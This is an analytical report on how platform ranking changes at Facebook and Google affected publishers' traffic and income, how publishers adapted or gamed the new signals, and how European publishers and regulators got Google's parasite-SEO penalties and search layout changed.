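The largest measured effect comes from a later series of changes. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing people less news and political content. It extended the policy to all users in 2022, tightened it in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, which had drawn 7.9 billion reactions since 2016. It compares them with almost 400,000 posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

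Facebook announced nearly 400 policy changes in those years, and the changes didn't always take effect on the announced dates. Talaga and colleagues therefore used a statistical program to search the data for moments when reactions to news shifted. It found 11, which they matched to announcements and to events such as elections. They then estimated the average number of reactions to a typical post in each period between shifts, and used difference-in-differences to compare the change for news with the change for the other pages.

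Reactions to a typical news post fell 78 percent, from 2,397 in the year to March 2021 to 520 in the period that began in June 2023. The decline came in steps, two of which were significantly larger for news than for the comparison pages. One came in April 2022, as Facebook was extending the policy to more users, and the other in June 2023, after it had tightened the rules. Publishers hadn't cut back on posting. Before 2021, reactions to news and to the other pages had followed similar trends, which supports the comparison.

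The 78 percent drop depends partly on the starting point, because the year to March 2021 included a presidential election, when interest in news is unusually high. A typical post had drawn 1,551 reactions in the period before that year, and the drop from that level is about two thirds.

The comparison pages were also exposed to the policy. Reactions to their posts rose by 78 percent over the same years, and some of that gain may have come from news taking up less space in people's feeds. If reactions to news would otherwise have grown by the full 78 percent, the loss would be 88 percent, since 0.22 / 1.78 is 0.12. The comparison is good evidence that Facebook users hadn't simply stopped reacting to posts, but it probably exaggerates how much publishers lost.

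The policy demoted reliable and unreliable outlets together, so it doesn't fit the description of a corrective update well. Yet it shows that an operator can greatly reduce a whole industry's visibility, and that this may have little effect on visits. In audience data for some of the same news organisations, the number of monthly website visitors stayed fairly stable while reactions on Facebook collapsed. These were large national outlets that readers could easily find in other ways, and Talaga and colleagues warn that smaller or local ones may have fared differently.

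Facebook's week-long block of all news in Australia in February 2021 provides a rough check on how much traffic was at stake, because no ranking change could remove more news from Facebook than a complete block. Domestic traffic to news websites fell by about 13 percent, according to Chartbeat figures that Bailo and colleagues cite. By then, though, publishers were already less reliant on Facebook than they had been at its peak, and a week is too short for lasting effects to appear.

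### Did the worst or the most dependent publishers lose most?

A well-aimed correction should hurt low-quality publishers more than good ones, and there is some evidence that Facebook's changes did. Talaga and colleagues sorted their 40 outlets into three quality groups using ratings from fact-checkers and similar organisations. Over the whole period, posts from the low-quality group drew 2,924 reactions on average, compared with 915 for the high-quality group. While the policy against news was in force, all three groups fell to similar levels, so the low-quality outlets fell furthest. However, the gap between the groups had been statistically clear only around presidential elections, so some of the extra loss may reflect the end of the 2020 campaign rather than Facebook's changes.

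Facebook also made a narrower correction in November 2020, when it tried to improve the quality of news in the feed around the election. Talaga and colleagues cite an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million American desktop users, which found that daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the intervention, but that it had little effect on their month-to-month traffic.

The demotion of engagement bait hurt the newest sites most. Chiou and Tucker's estimates imply that the newest quarter of their sites lost about 37 percent of their Facebook referrals, with no clear loss among the older three quarters. They suspect that newer sites used more bait because they had fewer loyal readers. But they didn't examine the posts themselves, so they can't tell which new sites relied on bait.

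They also found that people logged off Facebook about 20 percent less often, relative to Twitter, after the demotion. They take this as a sign that users liked the cleaner feed. That would make the demotion a good example of a correction that helped users but hurt some publishers, but the finding rests on only 12 monthly totals. Fewer logoffs could also mean that people were visiting less.

When a platform demotes a publisher, the publisher's total traffic falls by roughly the platform's share of its visits multiplied by the percentage drop in those visits. In early 2018 Facebook supplied 12 percent of desktop traffic to the humour site 9gag and 85 percent of traffic to Viral Thread, according to Digiday. From January to February, the rate at which people interacted with their Facebook posts fell by 50 percent for 9gag and 32 percent for Viral Thread. If visits from Facebook fell by the same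 percentages, Viral Thread lost 27 percent of its traffic and 9gag lost only 6 percent of its desktop traffic, even though interaction with 9gag's posts fell further.

The Australian outlets fit this pattern. Between October 2017 and March 2018, Facebook's share of visits to social news sites fell from almost 40 percent to 20 percent. If visits from other sources stayed constant, these sites lost about 60 percent of their visits from Facebook and a quarter of their total visits. Newspapers and public broadcasters got only about a tenth of their visits from Facebook, so they couldn't have lost nearly as large a share of their total.

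The two public broadcasters gained reactions, comments and shares after January 2018. Bailo and colleagues think this may be because Facebook began favouring sources that people trusted. Yet one of the two, SBS, told the Australian competition regulator that fewer people were seeing its news on Facebook. Both can be true, since a smaller audience can respond more often. This is a reason to be careful with studies that count reactions, since such counts can't show how many people saw a post.

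### From lost visitors to lost income and jobs

A moderate loss of traffic can wipe out a company's profit. For example, a site that earns $100,000 a month from advertising, in proportion to its visits, and has fixed costs of $90,000 makes a monthly profit of $10,000. Losing 6 percent of its traffic, as 9gag is estimated to have done, would cut that profit to $4,000. Losing 27 percent, the estimate for Viral Thread, would leave it losing $17,000 a month, and it would have to cut staff, borrow or close. A nonprofit funded by grants and donations might lose as many readers without any immediate effect on its budget.

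LittleThings, a publisher of inspirational stories and recipes, was the best-known casualty of the 2018 change. It had more than 12 million Facebook followers and about 100 employees before it closed on February 27, 2018. In a memo to staff, which Business Insider's *Facebook's algorithm has wiped out a once-flourishing digital publisher* printed, the company blamed Facebook's decision to prioritize friends and family. The change had cut its organic traffic, the visits it didn't pay for and its most profitable ones, by more than 75 percent.

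According to the memo, LittleThings was already in a weak position after large setbacks in August 2017. It put itself up for sale in November because it didn't want to wait for the next Facebook update, and by early February it had several offers. When the traffic collapsed, the buyers withdrew, and the company risked breaching its bank loan terms. If this account is accurate, LittleThings would probably have been sold had the change come a few months later.

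Its managers had also made choices that left it exposed. According to Digiday's *Live by the algorithm, die by the algorithm*, its chief executive, Joe Speiser, said in 2016 that a publisher would be fine if it kept adapting to Facebook. The company moved to larger offices and built a studio for Facebook's live video service. It tried search, Instagram and television apps, but none brought in much money. Nearly all its income came from automated advertising, and that income fell along with its audience. One media buyer blamed the closure entirely on the algorithm change, while another pointed to competition from older lifestyle brands.

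LittleThings wasn't the only site to close. CJR's *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down* (2018) reported that Cox Media was closing Rare, a conservative news site with 2.3 million Facebook fans, after its traffic collapsed. These two cases don't show how common such failures were, because reporters notice companies that close and have less reason to write about those that lose a third of their visitors and survive. The statistical studies, by contrast, are not good at detecting small sites that disappear, because Chiou and Tucker included only sites that received referrals in at least half of the months they studied, and Talaga and colleagues followed established national outlets. The studies also can't detect sites that nobody started because relying on Facebook had become too risky.

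Job losses are even harder to add up. The 100 people at LittleThings lost their jobs whatever the causes of its closure, and a mobile games company later bought and relaunched the site. HouseFresh cut staff after a Google update that moved other sites up, and some of those sites may have hired people. A full account would have to track employment at both the sites that gained and the sites that lost, and compare it with what would have happened without the update.

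## How do dependents adapt, and does that undo the correction?

A business that loses visitors because of a ranking update will usually try to win them back before it closes, sues or lobbies. It works out what the new ranking rewards and supplies more of it. If plumbers whom the marketplace demoted for careless work start taking more care, the correction has worked. But if they talk customers out of complaining, complaints fall without the work getting any better.

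### When people aim at the signal

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people according to their features x. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and will change x only if that costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for people as they were before any change.

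In their example, a school admits children based on the number of books in their homes. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but parents could fill an attic with unread ones to get their child admitted. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose a place at the school is worth $300 to a family and books cost $5 each, so a family will buy up to 60. A school that wants children from homes with more than 100 books can require 160. Families that start with more than 100 will buy any they still need, while those with fewer will find it too expensive. The school now selects the right children, but some of their parents have spent money on books only to qualify.

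Hardt and colleagues tried a method of this kind on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They also proved that, under some assumptions about how hard gaming is, no efficient method can get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a similar result for locally best rules, meaning rules that no small change would improve. An operator therefore can't count on calculating a rule that people won't game.

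In practice, operators often respond by retraining on newer data, which already reflect the gaming. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result when an operator uses the rule θ. The operator's average loss is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single case Z. The rule appears twice, because it both judges the data and helps to produce them. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that it produces itself, so that retraining returns the same rule.

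Suppose the plumbing marketplace finds that plumbers who post photographs of finished jobs do better work, and that a weight of 6 on photographs best predicts good work. Once photographs count, careless plumbers post them too. Each point of weight lowers the best weight in the next round of data by half a point, so retraining turns a weight of w into 6 − 0.5w. The weight goes from 6 to 3, then to 4.5 and 3.75, and eventually settles at 4, by which point the signal has lost a third of its value.

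If plumbers respond three times as strongly, each point of weight lowers the best weight by 1.5. The first retraining cuts the weight from 6 to zero, assuming it can't be negative. Careless plumbers then stop providing photographs, which makes photographs informative again, and the next retraining raises the weight back to 6. The weight keeps switching between 6 and zero, although there is a stable weight of 2.4, which retraining would leave unchanged.

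Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, with a suitable loss function, retraining settles if a small change in the rule has only a small effect on the data, and may never settle otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that learning algorithms reach stability in a much wider range of cases. But a stable rule need not be a good one. At a weight of 4, the marketplace finds no reason in its data to change anything, even though careless plumbers are spending time on photographs that don't help customers.

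In the model of Jury and Contestant, people's true quality never changes, so every adaptation is a kind of deception. Performative prediction also covers the plumber who actually takes more care. Whether plumbers deceive or improve depends largely on what each costs. A plumber who stands to gain $300 a month will spend $50 on photographs before doing $200 of extra work. If the marketplace ranks plumbers on refunds instead, and hiding a refund costs $400, the extra work is cheaper.

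### How far can a platform move people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of an operator's influence over its participants:

P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do if the operator took action f, and dist measures the difference between them. If an update would lead half of a site's creators to make their videos four minutes longer while the other half changed nothing, the site's performative power over video length is at least two minutes.

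In their model, a participant will spend no more on adapting to a platform than the platform is worth to them over the best alternative. If a top place on the platform is worth $500 a month and another site would bring in $350, the participant will spend at most $150 a month. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a search engine's power over what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results in about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Because position affects traffic this much, sites have a strong reason to adapt to whatever the ranking rewards.

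### What Facebook's 2018 change rewarded

Facebook's friends-and-family change, which affected publishers' traffic very unevenly, is the best-documented case of adaptation. Mark Zuckerberg said it would improve people's well-being by replacing passive viewing with contact between friends, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

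Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, and Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 1,000 likes would earn 1,000 points, while a post that provoked an argument with 50 long comments would earn 1,500 from the comments alone.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the site's ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming Facebook, but Facebook's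 own researchers also concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage.

In April 2019, two of those researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works." Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

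The change achieved some of its aims. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and comments fell more slowly. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy and meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook counted comments as a success, so arguments that made feeds worse also improved the company's figures.

This made the change hard to repair. Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 the company did so for civic and health information. Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the repair widely if it materially reduced interactions. Facebook did gradually cut the weight of the angry reaction from five to zero by October 2020, according to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). By then the company too had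 come to depend on the behaviour its ranking encouraged.

### Did parties and publishers really become more negative?

Parties that attack their opponents have an interest in blaming an algorithm, so their claims need checking. Dominik Batorski, the founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined Polish parties' posts for the Washington Post. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happens elsewhere. Even so, given his results, the 80 percent figure can't be applied to Polish parties in general.

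The tracking company NewsWhip found that engagement with news on Facebook in early 2019 was 50 percent higher than in 2018. Stories about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019), which summarised the data, cautioned that such stories might have risen regardless of the algorithm. The figures also measure readers' reactions, so they can't show whether publishers changed what they posted.

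Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the Facebook pages of local parties across the United States in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*. In the first half of 2018, users shared Democratic posts 222,297 times and Republican posts 150,862 times, according to Kissell's (2022) interview, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*. A year later, Democratic posts had 800,659 shares and Republican posts had 1,684,586, although the Democrats posted more often.

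No similar shift occurred on Twitter, so a general rise in Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. But the shift came in autumn 2018, months after Facebook announced its change and around the midterm elections. Meta, Facebook's owner, called the suggested link "implausible" and pointed to the divisive election, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

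Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, makes a stronger causal claim. He used Facebook's data on how Americans of different political leanings engaged with news from 2017 to 2019, and estimated how much the change increased users' exposure to people with similar views. For each 1 percent increase in that exposure, the engagement advantage of unreliable articles over reliable ones grew by 0.41 percent. Shaw measured readers' behaviour, so his result supports the claim that the change altered what spread. There is less evidence that it altered what parties and publishers chose to post, and most of that evidence is their own statements.

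Some of those statements came from publishers that had no complaints. For the Reuters Institute report *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, Cornia, Sehl and colleagues (2018) interviewed 21 editors and managers at 12 newspapers and broadcasters in six European countries. The Italian news site TgCom24 had set up a new social media unit and increasingly chose and wrote stories to start debates among users. It said it was doing better than before the algorithm change.

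TgCom24, La Repubblica and Poland's TVN24 posted more often after the change, and their total interactions rose. Le Monde and the French broadcaster LCI posted less often and lost almost a third of theirs. This doesn't prove posting more was a good strategy, since more posts can bring more total interactions even if each post gets fewer. The Times changed nothing, and its interactions rose 14 percent, more than any of the others.

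Accounts can also offset a demotion by posting more. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) analysed 2.5 million posts by 901 Italian accounts from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes Meta's policy of showing people less political content. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell by 72 percent, from about 53,000 to 15,000. Accounts that the paper classes as extremist had only a modest drop in views per post, and they posted so much more that their total weekly reach rose. For example, an account that loses 20 percent of its views per post but publishes 40 percent more posts ends up with 12 percent more views. The extremist accounts may have had other reasons to post more, and the policy seems to have affected each of their posts less.

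### When adaptation is the aim

In 2012 YouTube moved from ranking videos mainly by clicks to ranking them by watch time. Ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles, because a click counted even if the viewer left at once. Suppose a misleading video gets 1,000 clicks and holds viewers for 12 seconds on average, while an honest one gets 400 clicks and holds them for five minutes. The misleading video ranks higher by clicks but lower by watch time, with 200 minutes to the honest video's 2,000.

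A creator who responds with an honest title and a better video has done what YouTube wanted. But if viewers watch half of a video whatever its length, padding it from 8 to 16 minutes doubles its watch time without adding anything of value. The change removed most of the reward for misleading titles but created a reward for padding. *Performative Power*, by Hardt and colleagues, uses watch time as an example of what a platform might predict and lists video length among the features creators might adjust in response.

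Google's 2015 mobile-friendliness change was harder to game. Google announced in February that from April 21 it would favour pages that worked well on phones in mobile searches, and it offered a free test. To pass, a page needed, among other things, text that was readable without zooming and links far enough apart to tap accurately. Owners who rebuilt their sites only to protect their rankings therefore still made them easier to use on phones. Rebuilding cost money, and a page with poor content could pass, but most of the adaptation did what the correction was meant to do.

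Advance notice helped because owners could adapt before they lost visitors. It would have helped much less with Facebook's change. Google could test directly for readable text, but Facebook used comments as a stand-in for meaningful contact, so more warning would have given publishers more time to learn how to provoke comments.

### Relying less on one platform

Dependents can also adapt by finding other sources of visitors. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change was the final straw after years of shifting policies. All 12 organisations in the Reuters Institute study wanted to spread their efforts across more social networks, and publishers also turned to newsletters, phone notifications and search. Yet Facebook still received the clear majority of their social media spending because it brought them the most traffic.

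Newspapers that lived on subscriptions felt safer, though some relied on Facebook advertising to sell them. Poland's Gazeta Wyborcza made up to 20 percent of its digital sales through Facebook, mostly with paid campaigns. On one day in August 2018, Cornia and colleagues counted an average of 19 sponsored posts at the five organisations that focused on selling subscriptions, compared with four at the other seven. These newspapers had less to lose from a drop in free reach, but a rise in advertising prices would hurt them more.

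In Talaga and colleagues' study, large American outlets kept their website audiences when their Facebook reactions collapsed after 2021, though not necessarily because they had diversified on purpose.

Diversification doesn't undo a correction. A publisher with other sources of readers has less to gain from gaming a new ranking and less reason to fight it. But it also has less reason to make improvements the operator wants. Many sites rebuilt their pages for phones because they couldn't easily replace the visitors Google sent.

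### The optimisation industry

Many site owners pay someone else to work out what makes a page rank well. Search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of helping pages rank higher, supports consultants, software companies, conferences and a trade press.

Clients pay because a high position is valuable. Suppose a shop in first place gets 10,000 clicks a month, each worth 50 cents. If slipping one place lost it 42 percent of them, as in the experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, it would lose $2,100 a month, so it could sensibly pay a consultant up to that amount to stay first. Its rival in second place has a similar reason to pay, but only one of them can be first, so much of this spending may cancel out unless it also improves the pages.

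Search consultants make it harder for an operator to prevent gaming by keeping its ranking rule secret. Hardt and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification* that outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. A consultant with 200 clients can compare the pages that rose in an update with those that fell, which the owner of a single recipe site can't do. Consultants then spread whatever the ranking rewards. In 2015 that meant pages that people could read on their phones, but consultants can spread a trick just as quickly.

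Optimisers also come to depend on the current ranking, because their software, training and reputations are built around it. An update makes some of this worthless but also brings in worried clients, so an optimiser can profit from a change that ruins a publisher. A correction threatens optimisers more if it leaves them nothing to sell, for example by making the ranking respond only to improvements that clients must make themselves. Staff in a publisher's social media unit have a similar stake, since their jobs depend partly on there being a formula to learn.

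Optimisers also share findings in forums and at conferences, which gives site owners some of the organisation that Olson thought large groups lacked. Optimisers are well placed to notice when an update demotes good sites by mistake, but they may also complain because it stopped a technique they sold from working. An operator that hears from them has to work out which has happened.

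## When have dependents got a ranking change weakened or reversed?

A business that can't adapt to a correction, or thinks it shouldn't have to, can try to make the operator withdraw it. European news publishers had the clearest success, after campaigning for about 16 months against one of Google's spam rules. In August 2026, Google stopped applying the rule's penalties to searches made in 30 countries.

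### The fault Google set out to fix

Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its page. Google's systems generally treat a new page as about as good as the rest of its site, so the lender's page ranks higher there than it would on the lender's own site. People who click on it think they are dealing with the respected site. Search specialists call this practice parasite SEO, and Google calls it site reputation abuse.

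On March 5, 2024, Google announced a rule against publishing third-party pages "with little or no first-party oversight or involvement" in order to exploit the host site's ranking (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). A newspaper could keep its coupon pages if it was actively involved in producing them, for example by getting the coupons directly from shops. Site owners had two months to prepare. Human reviewers began imposing penalties in early May, and Forbes removed its coupon directory that month, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

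On November 19, 2024, Google removed the condition about oversight, effective the same day. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google explained that it had reviewed many business arrangements, including licensing deals and partial ownership, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host site made it fair to exploit that site's ranking. A newspaper that carefully edited its coupon pages could now receive the same penalty as one that had never looked at them, if a reviewer decided the pages were there to exploit the newspaper's ranking.

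Google had reason to distrust claims of oversight, because a publisher can put an editor's name on a page the editor never edited. But dropping the oversight condition also took away a defence from publishers whose oversight was real.

### The publishers' case and Google's reply

Google began enforcing the rule in Europe in January 2025. That April, four associations of press publishers asked the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, to take immediate measures. In a joint letter published by EMMA, the magazine publishers' association, they wrote that outlets in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Italy had reported sharp drops in their rankings, and that many others were keeping quiet because they feared retaliation. The associations already existed and could complain for their members, so no single newspaper had to confront Google. The German media company ActMeraki filed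 a formal complaint the same month, according to Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025).

The most damaging example for Google, if accurate, came from Richard Reeves, who heads a British association of online publishers. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes him describing a publisher that ended its deals with coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the rule and moved all the work in-house. Google penalised it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves also complained that publishers couldn't tell how much freelance work was safe. Google had said that freelance work alone didn't break the rule, but its reviewers also judged a page's purpose, which a publisher would find hard to prove.

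The publishers' broader argument was that commercial pages pay for journalism. In *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), News Media Europe, one of the four associations, describes a struggling local newspaper that hosts a sponsor's content to fund its reporting. It accepts that such a publisher is trying "to monetise its reputation", so it disagrees with Google only about whether this is wrong. Its argument is strongest for a clearly labelled page that the newspaper has checked. It is weak for the payday loan page, because the newspaper's need for money doesn't help a reader who mistakes the lender for the newspaper.

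Google replied that sites competing on their own content lose places in the rankings to sites that rent out their reputations, and that many smaller creators supported the rule. A spokesperson also told Brussels Signal (2025) that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found that Google did not apply the rule in a discriminatory way. Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, alleged that Google had launched its own coupon services straight after penalising its rivals. If true, that would give Google a commercial motive and make the verdict on its rule "mixed".

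Some critics of Google also disliked the complaint. According to PPC Land, the content strategist Lars Lofgren argued that large publishers had won an official investigation to protect their spam revenue, while small independent sites ruined by earlier updates got only a meeting with Google. His comparison fits Olson's theory, since the independent sites had no association that already had contacts at the Commission.

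### Why Google gave way in Europe

The Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to treat their business users fairly. The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting publishers' sites that carried content from commercial partners, according to CDE Almería, a documentation centre at a Spanish university. The Commission thought the policy affected a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Teresa Ribera, its executive vice-president, said the Commission wanted to be sure that news publishers weren't losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

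An outside check on Google is reasonable even if its rule against parasite SEO is a good one. Google wrote the rule, judged the pages and decided the appeals, and a publisher that disagreed had no comparable search engine to move to. But the Commission was concerned with publishers' access and revenue, and the searchers Google said it was protecting were not among the complainants.

In May 2026 Google offered changes to its spam policy, and the Commission gave interested parties until the following week to comment (Singh, 2026, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*). Google had a strong financial reason to settle, because a breach can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In July the Commission fined Google €460 million, or 0.13 percent of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet, in a separate case about search (Rijo, 2026, *Google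 faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). These figures imply a turnover of about €350 billion and a maximum fine of about €35 billion. The Commission would probably have imposed a far smaller fine, but even a one-in-ten chance of another €460 million fine has an expected cost of €46 million.

Google announced its concession on August 28, and it took effect two days later. Penalties under the rule no longer affect results for searches made from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google repeated its worry that an "overbroad application" of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it, according to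 Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

### What replaced the penalties

Google can still separate the offending section from the rest of its site, so "repeal" overstates what happened. Once separated, the section ranks over time on its own merits, and Google no longer presumes that its pages are as good as the rest of the site. PPC Land points out that a penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation removes the reason it ranked so high, but that a coupon section may end up in the same place either way.

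Suppose a page's score is the average of its own quality and the reputation of its site, both out of 100. A page on an independent coupon site, with 60 on both measures, scores 60. A poor coupon page with a quality of 40, hosted by a newspaper with a reputation of 90, scores 65 and ranks above the independent page. If Google assesses the newspaper's coupon section separately from the rest of the site, and the section's own reputation is 40, the newspaper's page drops to 40 and the independent page ranks above it.

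A second newspaper has the same reputation, but its coupon page is carefully made and has a quality of 75. The page is in a section that should have a reputation of 70. After separation, the page's score falls from 82.5 to 72.5, and it still ranks above the independent site. A penalty could have pushed both newspapers' pages to the bottom. In this simplified model, separation is a better correction than the one it replaced because it removes the advantage a page gets from the newspaper's reputation without punishing good work.

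Its weakness is that the section doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the main site's reputation, and Google hasn't said how long that takes. If it takes three months, a lender earning €10,000 a month from the higher ranking makes €30,000 before the advantage runs out, and can then rent space on another newspaper's site. Separation isn't automatic either. PPC Land warns that people who buy up news brands and fill them with gambling links now have less to fear in Europe.

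Google also lifted the existing penalties for searches in the EEA, so a newspaper's coupon page can now rank well in Berlin but badly in New York. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) called this the first time Google had applied a spam policy differently depending on the searcher's location. Google promised European sites quicker and fuller answers to appeals, with mediation for some disputes.

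Publishers outside Europe also benefited. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse (Parasite SEO) Policy* shows that Google rewrote its guidance for reviewers worldwide, though most coverage described the rule as unchanged outside Europe. Reviewers now ask whether the host site gave a page enough input or editorial oversight to make it part of the site. They are unlikely to penalise a coupon section that the publisher curates, labels as commercial and takes responsibility for. Google had ruled out this defence in November 2024.

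The publishers got a correction partly repaired and partly weakened. The original rule of March 2024 meets the three criteria for a corrective update fairly well. Google named the fault, the British trade magazine Press Gazette has documented a company that appeared to exploit news brands in this way, and searchers stood to benefit. The November version is harder to defend because it removed the distinction between careful and careless publishers. Google repaired the rule by restoring that distinction, but weakened the correction by ending penalties in Europe even for the payday loan page. The think tank ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) concentrates on the weakening.

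The geographic split lets researchers measure any harm to search results. They could run the same searches from Germany and from Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, and ask people to rate the results without knowing where they came from. If the German results are no worse, Google's penalties achieved little that separation can't.

### Comparison sites against hotels and airlines

The €460 million fine came from a longer dispute over what people see when they search for a hotel, a flight or a product. Google runs its own comparison services and showed them prominently in its results. Rival comparison and booking sites wanted those positions. Hotels and airlines also depend on Google, but they wanted customers to book with them directly.

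Suppose a room costs €100 and a booking site keeps €15 as commission. If a new layout moves 1,000 bookings a month from hotels' own websites to booking sites, the hotels lose €15,000 a month and the booking sites gain it.

Google changed its European search results in March 2024, when the Digital Markets Act began to apply to it. That May, groups representing airlines, hotels and retailers wrote to the European Commission, saying the changes risked favouring powerful intermediaries even more and reducing companies' direct sales. The comparison sites thought Google hadn't gone far enough. The Commission had opened proceedings on March 25, and a year later it reached the preliminary view that Google was breaking the law. Google maintained that its existing measures complied. In March 2026, 18 European industry and consumer organisations urged the Commission to issue a decision.

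On July 23, 2026, the European Commission held that Google ranked its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). The decision covers nine services, including shopping, flights, trains, lodging, sports results and games. According to Rijo, the Commission reasoned that a panel where people can filter and compare offers has become a service separate from search. It applied similar reasoning to a solitaire game that Google had programmed and displayed in its results.

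This reasoning helped comparison sites more than hotels. A booking site can argue that it offers a service similar to Google's hotel panel and deserves equal treatment. A hotel sells rooms, so it has no rival panel for Google to treat unfairly.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, and the new layout appeared on September 8. Mehta (2026) explains in *Google Search is being forced to change* that a specialised search service such as Booking.com or Expedia can now appear ahead of Google's own service. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that one such service appears at the top, followed by two more with less detail. Hotels, airlines and restaurants come below in a carousel, without the real-time prices that Google used to show. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

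Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, said the changes boosted online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses and made search worse for Europeans. An unnamed Google official called them the largest reduction in quality in the search engine's history, according to *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026). Hotels and airlines had made a similar point about intermediaries two years earlier, so the view isn't only Google's. But Google competes with the sites that moved up, and Stanciuc notes that every figure behind Google's warning about quality comes from Google itself.

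Here a regulator imposed the correction and the operator resisted it, the reverse of the usual positions. The comparison sites were an organised group that expected to gain from the change. The airlines and hotels also had national and European associations but failed to stop it, so organisation alone doesn't explain who won.

### A change that Facebook softened before launch

Dependents can also influence a change without complaining publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2020 that Facebook had planned in late 2017 to show less political news in its feed. Policy executives worried that this would hit right-leaning sites such as the Daily Wire too hard. Engineers redesigned the changes so that left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones would lose more than originally planned, and Mark Zuckerberg approved the result. Facebook said it hadn't made changes intended to affect individual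 publishers.

The redesign may have made the ranking fairer or less accurate, depending on why the first design affected right-leaning and left-leaning sites unevenly. Suppose the first design would have demoted 30 of 100 right-leaning sites and 10 of 100 left-leaning ones. If the extra 20 were good sites that the software had misjudged, sparing them made the ranking fairer. If they were bad sites, Facebook could equalise the numbers only by making the ranking less accurate, since it would have to spare 20 bad sites on the right, demote 20 good ones on the left, or do some of each.

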